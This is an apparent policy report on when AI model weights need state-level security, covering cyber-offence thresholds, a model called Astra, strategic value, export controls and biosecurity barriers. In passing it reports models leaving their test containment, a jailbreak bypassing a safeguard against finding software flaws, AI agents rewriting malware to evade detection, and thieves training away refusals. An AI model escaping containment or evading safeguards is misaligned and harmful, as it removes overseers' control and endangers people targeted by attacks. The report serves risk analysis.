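Some AI safety researchers argue that the weights need SL5 rather than SL4 once AI makes research ten times as fast. They want equally strong protection soon afterwards for research ideas and against unauthorised use inside the company. A foreign service that controlled the developer's machines could run its own weapons research there without copying anything. These researchers want a defence that would probably defeat a top-priority Chinese operation, with an 80 to 90 per cent chance of keeping the weights safe for two years.

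They recognise that "ten times as fast" could refer to labour or to progress. If it refers only to labour, and chips limit progress, they concede that complete protection against states may not be the most important precaution, but they would still want SL5. In the simple formula above, with a power of 0.3, ten times the labour doubles progress, which is the point at which Anthropic recommends SL4. They and Anthropic could therefore be recommending different levels of security for the same model.

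The case for SL5 is stronger than the case for SL4 if the aim is to stop the most capable states. A model that could speed up a country's whole AI programme is an obvious target for a top-priority operation, which SL4 is not meant to stop. SL4 would be enough only if those states chose not to mount such an operation, or had joined a credible safety regime.

Sceptics doubt that any security could protect a file in daily use from such an effort for two years. They also expect companies to refuse the isolation that SL5 requires, because it would nearly shut them down. They would rather plan for what happens after a theft. The first doubt is reasonable, but a defence that eventually fails can still be useful if it delays the theft. In the worked example, the theft saves the rival nine months because it happens on the first day. If better security delayed it by six months while the rival continued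 its own work, the stolen copy of that first model would save only three months.

The second doubt is more serious, because SL5 needs buildings and chips that take years to prepare. OpenAI says that it should have made significant progress on security for its Critical level by the time a model reaches High. It is right to start before a model reaches Critical, but the time between the two levels could be short. If the speed-up of research labour doubled every three months, as efficiency did in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, it would go from twofold to tenfold in about seven months.

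## Autonomous cyber offence

A model that is good at breaking into computers can help someone break into an AI company. The security a developer needs therefore depends on how much other developers' models can help attackers, as well as on what its own models can do.

### Levels of cyber ability

At the lowest level, a model answers questions and writes pieces of code for a hacker who directs every step. Someone who doesn't know what to ask gains little from it. At the next level, a model runs whole attacks by itself, but only against targets with ordinary defences. At the highest level, a model finds previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems and writes working exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control) for them without a person's help. OpenAI has thresholds for the two higher levels.

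| Level | What the model does | OpenAI threshold | Security, as of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Helps a person who directs the attack | None | None |
| Automated attacks | Runs whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | High | OpenAI's "High" controls |
| Unaided attacks on hardened systems | Develops exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out novel attacks when given only a general goal | Critical | No standard yet; OpenAI would halt development until it had one |

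Google has a single cyber level, which depends on harm rather than autonomy. Under Google's September 2025 definition, a model reaches the level if its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm on a severe scale. A model could therefore reach it without ever acting alone, by making thousands of criminals more productive, while a model that attacks hardened systems unaided might not if running it cost more than hiring hackers. Google's 2026 framework recommends security only slightly above SL2 for models at this level.

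Autonomy matters more for decisions about theft, because it determines who can use the stolen weights. A gang without skilled hackers can use only a model that needs no guidance. A state with many skilled hackers also gains from a model at the middle level of autonomy, because it saves the hackers time.

### The Astra case

Until August 2026, OpenAI had rated no model above High for cyber ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that after new tests of Astra, a model still in development, the company could not rule out Critical ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also strengthened protection of the model's weights, partly through encryption. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra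 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading lab committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that models from several leading labs left the environments meant to contain them during tests that summer. OpenAI's own incident gave it a second reason to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the measures on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many uses of Astra had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems. New monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered.

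OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later and reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits. OpenAI warned that the model might have remembered some of these flaws from its training, so the company built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

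The most realistic tests used a widely deployed browser and the core of an operating system. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. The experts found that this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

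An outside company, Irregular, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and one browser and one operating system are a small sample. The designation was therefore a cautious reading of the definition. Caution was reasonable because a test shows only what a model did with the time and tools it had, and someone who stole the model could give it more time and more tools.

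### The rule to halt development

OpenAI's April 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, but within about two weeks it designated Astra as Critical under the 2025 definition and released the model.

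Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on how strictly one reads it. Read leniently, the rule applied only once OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, and by then new controls were in place. Read strictly, it required OpenAI to stop all development of the model until it had a written standard, but OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. The wording allows the lenient reading because it requires OpenAI to specify a standard, not to publish one.

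A company that doesn't publish its standard can decide afterwards that whatever it did was enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 framework, had already criticised it for being vague about how much assurance the safeguards should provide, and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical models. OpenAI accepted real delays and costs over Astra, but outsiders cannot tell what level of security would have let it resume sooner or made it wait longer.

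### Theft and the two risk pathways

According to OpenAI's September post, Astra could cause severe harm if a malicious person used it or if it took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The post does not list theft of the weights as a third route. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, is likewise organised around containing models during research, keeping them aligned and preventing misuse.

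Besides the encryption, OpenAI's system card lists tighter access to saved copies of Astra, and monitoring and controls intended to stop anyone from removing the weights. It does not name the class of attacker that these measures should stop. The security reviews reported in December placed OpenAI at or just below SL3, so the measures probably do not protect against states.

Most of Astra's safeguards work only while OpenAI controls access. OpenAI gives vetted defenders a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In one evaluation of requests to create exploits that demonstrate a flaw, Astra completed 2.4 per cent under ordinary access and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue. A thief who stole Astra and trained away its refusals could expect a completion rate of at least 92 per cent. Even under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a wider set of cyber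 requests, so a thief might get much more help from it than vetted defenders do.

### Weaker attackers with better tools

If AI lets gangs mount OC4 operations, SL4 becomes necessary even for a developer concerned only with non-state actors.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the best public evidence of how far autonomous cyber offence has advanced. An activist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose targets and reviewed the stolen data. One criminal collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic's investigators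 no longer regard sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack.

These cases are stronger evidence that attacks will become more common than that they could beat SL3. Many of the criminals got in with stolen passwords or keys, and their targets were ordinary businesses rather than companies that isolate their most valuable files. States can also use informers, tampered hardware and physical break-ins, which a hacking model doesn't provide. A gang with a model like Astra might match a state at attacking software but still be far behind in these other methods.

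Even so, better software attacks could change the decision about SL4. In the invented example from earlier sections, SL4 costs an extra $500 million a year but is worth only $100 million against criminals. Suppose AI raises the criminals' chance of success from 2 to 10 per cent against SL3, and from 1 to 4 per cent against SL4. The benefit of SL4 then rises to 10 × 0.06 × $1 billion, or $600 million, which exceeds its extra cost even without any threat from states. This assumes that different gangs make the attempts, so that each success is a new loss.

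Attackers can use one model to help steal another. A developer whose models are poor at hacking but expert in biology therefore still needs better security once good hacking models are widely available. A cyber trigger based only on the developer's own models would miss this. If Rescorla's estimate that open-weight models lag by six months to a year applies to cyber ability, they will match Astra between March and September 2027. A developer that waits until then to order hardware for SL4 will be too late.

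### Models that defend their developer

The same models can also improve a developer's defences. OpenAI expects AI to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. A developer has its newest model before anyone else does, so it can search its own systems for weaknesses with a better tool than attackers have. In an internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses, while Sol broke into one. All but one of the test's flaws were previously unknown, so OpenAI had new weaknesses to report to the software's makers.

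A strong cyber model can make good security both more necessary and cheaper. The savings are mainly in software. The model doesn't speed up the design of secure chips or the vetting of employees, which account for much of the difference between SL3 and SL4. An AI system that defends a network also needs broad access to it, so the developer has to guard against that system as it would against a powerful insider.

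Anthropic seems less confident that defence will keep up. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company expects models to improve faster than defences, making determined attackers harder to stop.

If someone steals the weights, the developer loses its advantage over that attacker, who can now rehearse attacks against the model that guards the developer's network. The theft of a leading cyber model could therefore make later thefts easier, including thefts of models that are dangerous for other reasons.

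### What a leading state would gain

The main objection to this trigger is that leading states already have excellent hackers. The objection is stronger here than it was for biological weapons, because a state must be good at hacking to beat SL3 but may still lack good biologists. The states most able to steal a hacking model therefore need its skills least.

These states lack enough skilled people. If a model did four fifths of the work, the people who carried out 231 American cyber operations in 2011 could have carried out about 1,150. One of Anthropic's cases suggests that states see this advantage. An operator whom Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage used Claude throughout a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security products detected the operator's malicious software, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected,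 and the human stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

This case weakens the objection, because a service with plenty of expertise still found AI worth using. It also weakens the argument for expecting theft, because the operator got this help through Anthropic accounts rather than stolen weights. But a state might still steal the weights to use the strongest model without safeguards or monitoring, which an account doesn't allow.

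State attackers would also gain speed. Astra took 41 hours in total to break the official version of the browser. Even if a good human team could do the same in a few months, a government in a sudden crisis might not have that long.

A leading state would probably gain most from a larger supply of unknown software flaws. Each use of a flaw risks exposing it, and the software's maker can then fix it, so intelligence services save their best flaws for important targets. A service with a steady supply could use them on lesser targets too. Attacks that now require top priority in a powerful government might then become routine, and an AI developer would face more of them.

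This gain shrinks if defenders have the same model and fix the flaws first. How much it shrinks depends on how many flaws there are to find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that the model could find, and the thief and the defenders each find 20 of them at random. On average, both will find the same four, so the thief still has 16 after the defenders fix theirs. If there are only 25 flaws to find, both will find the same 16 on average, leaving the thief with four. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for important software.

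Onward transfer is also more dangerous for cyber ability than for biology, because a gang that receives the weights needs only computers to use them. Other states used a leaked NSA exploit in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, and a White House assessment put the damage from NotPetya alone at more than $10 billion. If one leak in four led to an attack on that scale, the added harm from a leak (*M* in the earlier formula) would be about $2.5 billion. In the invented example, SL4 would then pay for itself if the chance of onward transfer were at least 20 per cent, even if the state's own use of the model did no harm.

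### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

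The findings suggest that leading states do not already have everything such a model could offer. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new. That agency is part of GCHQ, one of the world's most experienced code-breaking services. This is not conclusive, because an agency that already knew of such a weakness would have good reason not to admit it.

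A weakness in encryption would be more useful to a state than to a gang. Intelligence services can intercept communications on a large scale and store encrypted messages for years, hoping to read them later. New encryption protects future messages but not the copies a state has already stored. A state that stole the model could therefore do great harm with it even if the weights spread no further.

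Withholding the method helps against people who can neither rediscover it nor steal the model. Against a capable state, it mostly gives others time to change their encryption. The amount of time depends on how soon the state would find the method by itself. Two companies succeeded separately, which suggests that a third developer with an equally strong model could too, and the announcement gives others a reason to look.

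Suppose a rival would take one year on average to find the method on its own, at a constant rate. After seven months, roughly when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have switched, the chance that it still lacks the method is e^(−7/12), or 56 per cent. If the rival also has a 30 per cent chance of stealing the model in that period, and the theft would reveal the method at once, the chance falls to 39 per cent. Perfect weight security would therefore raise the chance of keeping the method secret by 17 percentage points. If independent discovery would take five years on average, perfect security would raise that chance from 62 to 89 per cent, a gain of 27 points.

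Secrecy is therefore of limited use unless the developer can also protect the model. Weight security helps most when rivals are far from finding the method themselves, and neither measure works for long if they are close. Many organisations will need years to replace their encryption, but on the one-year assumption a rival would have a 95 per cent chance of finding the method within three years, even without theft.

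A developer also has to protect the model's findings. A mathematical method might fit in a few pages, so SL4's limits on outgoing data would not stop someone from taking it. A spy who copied the model's notes would have the method immediately, without having to run a stolen model. Stealing the weights would take longer but would also give the state a tool for finding the next weakness. For a model like this, SL4 has to cover the records of its work as well as its weights.

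If the security reviews reported the day before the announcement were right, the companies' secrecy protects the method much better from criminals than from the states that could make the most use of it.

### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic used an unreleased model to find security weaknesses, but its scaling policy has no cyber threshold that would require stronger protection for such a model. The blogger points out that cyber offence is not one of the four dangers the policy formally assesses.

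The October 2024 version of the policy listed cyber operations as a capability that Anthropic was still investigating. The company planned to consult experts on how much AI would worsen cyber threats and how much it would help reduce them, and it named staged releases and different levels of access as possible responses. This suggests that Anthropic set no threshold because it was unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and because it expected to manage the danger mainly by deciding who could use a model. It later did this with Mythos 5, giving selected defenders early access and delaying a general release until it had built the safeguards for Fable 5.

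The commentary mainly criticises Anthropic's August risk report for giving cyber ability no chapter or formal rating, even though it caused more of the changes in the report than anything else. Controlling access also does not address theft. Anthropic's response to OpenAI's pause has the same limitation. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, but this claim covers only models under Anthropic's control.

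The threshold could arguably be left out. The blogger considers GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, about as capable as Mythos 5. If such models are freely available, guarding Mythos 5 does little to keep hacking ability from anyone. However, the blogger gives no test results to support the comparison, and the argument would not apply to the stronger unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses.

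OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber ability, but only High for biology and below High for AI self-improvement. By those measures, Astra is a counterexample to the argument that a model with extreme cyber ability will probably also cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which already comes with a recommendation of SL4. A policy without a cyber threshold could leave a model like Astra with no more protection than one that helps novices make known weapons.

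## General strategic value

A model meets the general strategic value trigger when it would add so much to a state's military, economy or science that rivals would mount serious operations to take it, even if it crosses no named danger threshold. This trigger would cover a model like Astra even without a cyber threshold. It depends on how much a government would gain from having the model, while the other three triggers depend on something the model can do, such as replacing a weapons specialist.

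### Strategic and commercial value

A model's commercial value can be a poor guide to what a state would gain by stealing it. A popular companion chatbot might earn billions but be of no interest to intelligence services. A model that tracks submarines could be valuable to a state even if it had only one customer. Two companies may both profit from equally good coding assistants, but a state that already has a similar assistant gains little by stealing either.

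Revenue may be least informative about the models that states want most. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as AI companies approach automated research, more of a model's economic value will come from use inside the company than from customers. Companies also have too little commercial reason to protect strategic value. In Nevo's example, a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, and the backdoor costs the developer nothing in peacetime.

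Some of the evidence for AI's strategic importance is about how much governments and companies depend on it. According to Nevo, the value of American federal AI contracts rose by almost 1,200 per cent in the year to August 2023, to $4.6 billion, and the share of surveyed companies using AI to manage their cybersecurity rose from 17 to 55 per cent in fifteen months. If a country depends on a model, its rivals have a reason to tamper with the model, but not necessarily to steal it.

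### Why named thresholds might miss something

The simplest argument for the trigger is that states steal what is valuable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the data centres that train leading models as an "unprecedented concentration of value", and therefore includes highly motivated states among their likely attackers. This is a good reason to protect a data centre, but it doesn't help to decide which models inside it need SL4.

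A second argument is that a list of dangers will leave some out. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the closest thing to a strategic trigger in a company policy. It covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, and fast progress in any of these could upset the global balance of power. The company currently tests only for AI research, partly because models are probably strongest there and the ability is easier to assess. A model that was unusually good at designing missiles could therefore meet the threshold without any test revealing it.

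None of the three specific triggers covers mass surveillance either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export-control rule, cites an intelligence assessment that AI models could assist surveillance of whole populations and enable advanced military and intelligence applications. A repressive government would value a model that could read and interpret every message sent in the country.

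The third argument is that a leading general model has many uses at once. In the invented example from earlier sections, SL4 pays for itself if each state theft would add $1 billion of harm. A model whose theft would add $50 million of harm in each of twenty fields, from military logistics to chip design, would reach that total, even though no single field would justify SL4. A developer that compares each field with its own threshold would miss this. The added harm could disappear quickly, however, because one comparable general model would give the rival a substitute in all twenty fields.

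### Covered models

The draft SL5 standard lets developers choose the trigger. Thiergart and colleagues define "covered models" as frontier models that pass the capability thresholds the developer has designated as requiring SL5. Their main example is a company close to fully automating AI research, but a developer could also designate models for their general strategic value.

When a model is designated, the standard protects its weights, along with research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model, inputs an attacker could use to corrupt the designated model, and outputs a rival could use for distillation (training another model on them). For a model with many uses, this could include a large part of the company's work.

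The weakness of this definition is that the company paying for SL5 decides which models need it. If Nevo is right that companies bear only part of the harm from theft, they will designate too few models. A more independent test, based on the standard's threat model, could cover any model that a government would plausibly mount a billion-dollar operation to steal. Intelligence agencies are better placed than developers to judge this, since they may know what rival services are looking for.

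The phrase "covered models" also has another meaning in American policy, and a model could be covered in one sense but not the other. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government invites companies to show it certain models before releasing them. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI.

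### Objections to the trigger

Strategic value is a vague standard that could apply to every leading model. If Rescorla is right about the gap between American and Chinese models, each new leading American model has some strategic value on the day its training ends. If any strategic value were enough to require SL4, a company would need SL4 for every such model, and a trigger would serve no purpose.

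Nevo's plan to prepare for SL5 in advance would make a late decision less harmful. It includes small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them, partly for "emergency" use with models that turn out to be critical only after training. But moving a model there would not undo a theft that happened during training.

One could also accept that the trigger covers every leading model. Shielded buildings, vetted staff and secure chips serve one model after another, and a developer that expects to stay near the frontier cannot adopt them for one model and drop them for the next. In practice, strategic value is therefore more useful for deciding which companies need SL4 than which models do. This makes the trigger easier to apply, but makes it harder for a company to avoid the cost by keeping a particular model below a threshold.

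Secrecy is a more serious problem. A government has some reason to keep a strategic threshold classified, because rivals could learn from the details what it values or fears. But companies cannot plan for a threshold they don't know, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are protecting the public or favouring domestic firms. The preview arrangement that RUSI describes puts the American government ahead of every other user, including allied governments. A foreign hospital or bank that relies on American models might reasonably see this as protectionism.

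The trigger also protects a national lead more than it protects the public. A model that is excellent at ordinary work but has no especially dangerous skill would have limited use for a terrorist group, so *M*, the harm from onward transfer, is small. The case for SL4 then depends almost entirely on *D*, the harm from the rival state's own use. American law does treat a lead as a security interest. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as quoted by the Bureau of Industry and Security, national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology.

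### Four possible measures

A workable trigger would need to be based on something measurable. In another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) sketch one scheme based on training compute and another based on government use. A trigger could also use the length of the lead or the share of a country's research done with the model.

| Measure | How to check it | How to game it |
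|---|---|---|
| Training cost or compute | Registration of training runs; audits of chip use and spending | Leave out preliminary runs, or train on a larger model's outputs |
| Months of lead | Private tests against the best rival and open-weight models | Make the model underperform, or choose tests that flatter a competitor |
| Military or intelligence use | Government contracts and the classification of the data | Give the government a well-guarded copy and leave the original exposed |
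| Share of national research | Usage logs and surveys of laboratories | Spread the work over several models, or count trivial tasks |

Training compute is the easiest measure to verify. Under the scheme that Mitch and colleagues describe, companies would register each training run with its estimated number of operations and the source of the computing power. A model that took more than 10^26 operations would need defences against state attackers, while one between 10^23 and 10^26 would need only baseline security. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. At the historical pace, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take only about 1.4 × 10^25 by December 2026, so an equally capable model would then need only baseline security. A spending threshold has the same problem, and companies can also choose which salaries and failed experiments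 to count.

**Months of lead** is the closest measure of the harm that a theft adds. In the invented example, SL4 broke even at a lead of a little under five months. A model that started nine months ahead would fall below that threshold after about four months, so this measure, unlike the others, shows when protection is no longer worth its cost. However, the lead is hard to estimate precisely. Rescorla's estimate of the gap spans six months, which is wider than the difference between a model that clearly qualifies and one that doesn't. A rival's best model may also be secret, and a government that knows about it may not want to reveal its sources.

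**Military or intelligence use** is easy for a government to check because it knows what it buys. In the second RAND scheme, a model would need the equivalent of SL5 if agencies used it with Secret or Top Secret data, for example in intelligence analysis or military decisions. It would need SL4 if they used it with certain law-enforcement or infrastructure data. The main purpose is to stop attackers from altering a model that officials rely on. An open-weight model that summarised secret cables would need strong protection against tampering, but attackers would gain nothing by stealing its original weights. Mitch and colleagues also point out that companies can supply agencies through approved cloud services without applying all the same controls to their own development systems. A rule based on government use would have to cover both the cloud services and the development systems.

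The share of a country's research done with a model would show how much the country depends on it, and logs could provide a rough figure. Anthropic has estimated how much of its own research Claude leads, so a company can at least attempt such a measurement. But the share is a poor measure of what a rival would gain by stealing the model. A new model's share is zero on the day it is finished, when its lead is greatest. And if three interchangeable models each do a tenth of a country's research, stealing one gives little to a rival that already has another.

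### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

The United States has already tried to control weights as a strategic good. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out a rule that required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to many countries. The law firm Milbank's summary, *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025), explains that officials would generally presume they should refuse a licence. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could move their weights abroad without one, except to countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also set security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad and came with controls on advanced chips.

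The government gave the same two reasons that developers give for weight security. It wanted to keep malicious actors from using AI for weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance, and to preserve American leadership. The rule's exemptions fit the first premise of the case for defence against states, which is that a state must want what it steals. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, however much compute it had used, so control depended in effect on a closed model's lead over open-weight models. A foreign rival could free weaker American models from control by publishing a stronger one, but it would gain little because it would already have the better model.

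Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before that deadline the new administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, still promised to keep the technology "out of the hands of our adversaries".

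GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the department had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule, although news reports a year earlier had called its action a rescission. The rule remains in the Code of Federal Regulations, but officials do not enforce it. GAO also quotes the department's aim of maintaining "global AI dominance". One administration restricted weights to preserve an American lead, and the next dropped the restriction for much the same reason. People can therefore agree that a model has strategic value and still disagree about how to protect that value, or whether selling the model widely would serve it better.

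### The June 2026 order on model access

The same administration intervened much more abruptly a year later. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

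Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn, names China and Russia among those countries.

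The underlying worry seems to have been narrower. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details, but that it understood the government to have learned of a jailbreak. According to Dawn, the method got around a safeguard against using Fable 5 to find software flaws. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. If so, it added little to what foreign services could already do. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later told a congressional committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

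The order was therefore worded in terms of strategic value, although the concern was mainly about cyber ability. If the government had published a cyber threshold, Anthropic could have known in advance what the government objected to. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could still identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control based on them. The episode also illustrates the objection about secrecy. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and members of Congress complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

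The government soon relaxed its controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks". Within days the department lifted the remaining controls on both models. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

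It is unclear whether the department had the authority to act. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no source code or technology. Mayer Brown notes that a bill then before Congress would grant power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

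The order had a more basic limitation as protection against state attackers, because it controlled who could send requests to the models, and a spy who copied the weights would not need an account. It also made theft more attractive, as stricter product filters do. A government that restricts access for strategic reasons therefore has a reason to insist on stronger weight security too.

The case also shows that military contracts are a flawed measure of strategic value, because a model can be worth stealing for a foreign army even if the developer's own army doesn't use it. Dawn reports that the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

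### Two test cases

A strong general model could cross none of the named thresholds and still be nine months ahead of anything a rival state has. If it were worth $10 billion a year to that state, mostly through better management, engineering and medicine, stealing it would give the rival about $7.5 billion of benefit before it would have caught up on its own. If a tenth of that benefit were military, and only military progress counted as harm, the theft would add $750 million of harm, which is below the $1 billion at which SL4 pays for itself in the invented example. If all of the rival's progress counted as harm, civilian gains such as better hospitals would become a reason for tighter security. The harm would then be $7.5 billion, which easily justifies SL4 but is well short of the $25 billion needed for SL5.

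Such a model may not stay below the thresholds for long. Engineering and software skills are useful for both AI research and hacking, so a model far ahead at general work will probably be close to one of the thresholds. It is hard to find a leading model that is valuable to armies and laboratories but crosses none of them. Testing for capabilities in the other fields Anthropic names, especially weapons development, would cover much of what the thresholds miss without a trigger as broad as strategic value.

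A narrow model can be dangerous but have little strategic value. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help people without expertise design and produce weapons. A state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from help aimed at beginners, so a strategic trigger would leave the model with ordinary protection. The bureau's compute threshold of 10^26 operations probably wouldn't cover it either, because specialised biology models have generally used far less. The biological and chemical thresholds would have to cover it instead.

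Terrorists would have no use for a model whose only skill is finding submarines from ocean sensor data, and no danger threshold would cover it, but a rival navy might give its theft top priority. Strategic value works well as a trigger for such a model because the military use is specific and officials can say what harm its theft would do. Governments already classify information of this kind, so they could require protection for the model without claiming that every leading general model is a state secret.

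## Physical chokepoints and downstream defences

A thief who has copied a model's weights still has to run the model, which takes chips and electricity, and then use its answers to cause harm, for example by making a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's network. Obstacles at either step reduce the harm that a theft adds, and so reduce the level of security that a capability justifies.

A shortage of chips limits everything a thief might do with a model, from hacking to weapons research. Screening DNA orders and fixing software each prevent only one kind of harm, but they work whichever model the attacker uses, including one anybody can download.

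An obstacle reduces the harm from a theft only to the extent that the model can't help the attacker past it. Suppose a group has to design a weapon and then make it. A stolen model raises its chance of a working design from 5 to 60 per cent, and it has a 10 per cent chance of making the weapon with or without the model. The theft then raises its overall chance of success from 0.5 to 6 per cent. If controls on materials cut the second chance to 1 per cent, the increase is a tenth as large, and so is the added harm. But if the model is also good at solving problems in the laboratory, the second chance rises too, and the developer has overestimated the obstacle. (These numbers are invented.)

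### Barriers in biology

Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. Some of these companies screen orders by comparing them with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to do this, says they have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. An attacker can still look for a company that doesn't screen, so screening by these members wouldn't necessarily stop 80 per cent of attackers.

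American law does not generally require screening. A 2024 federal policy would have required researchers with government grants to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but that deadline passed without a replacement. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require screening.

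Screening also misses some of what it should catch. In a test reported in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised pieces of a regulated virus to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise their genes. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The team ran this test entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. The result suggests that screening can improve quickly but needs constant updating as AI design tools get better. Some laboratories now have machines that make DNA on the spot, which bypass screening unless the maker has built in a check.

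Controls on other materials and equipment are probably more useful against chemical weapons than biological ones. Larger chemical attacks need proportionally more ingredients, and governments track many of those ingredients under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Microbes multiply, so a small sample can be enough, and much of the equipment for growing them is standard in hospitals, universities and breweries.

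Laboratory skill may be the strongest barrier for beginners, judging by the trial in which almost all novices failed with or without AI. It is also the barrier better models are most likely to erode, by giving clearer guidance or operating automated equipment. Contract laboratories could also weaken it if they don't check what their customers' work is for.

Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures limit the damage after an attack. In 2020 a Western country first authorised a fully tested coronavirus vaccine nearly eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and governments have since adopted a goal of 100 days. Progress towards that goal depends on politics as well as science. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are the fastest kind to design.

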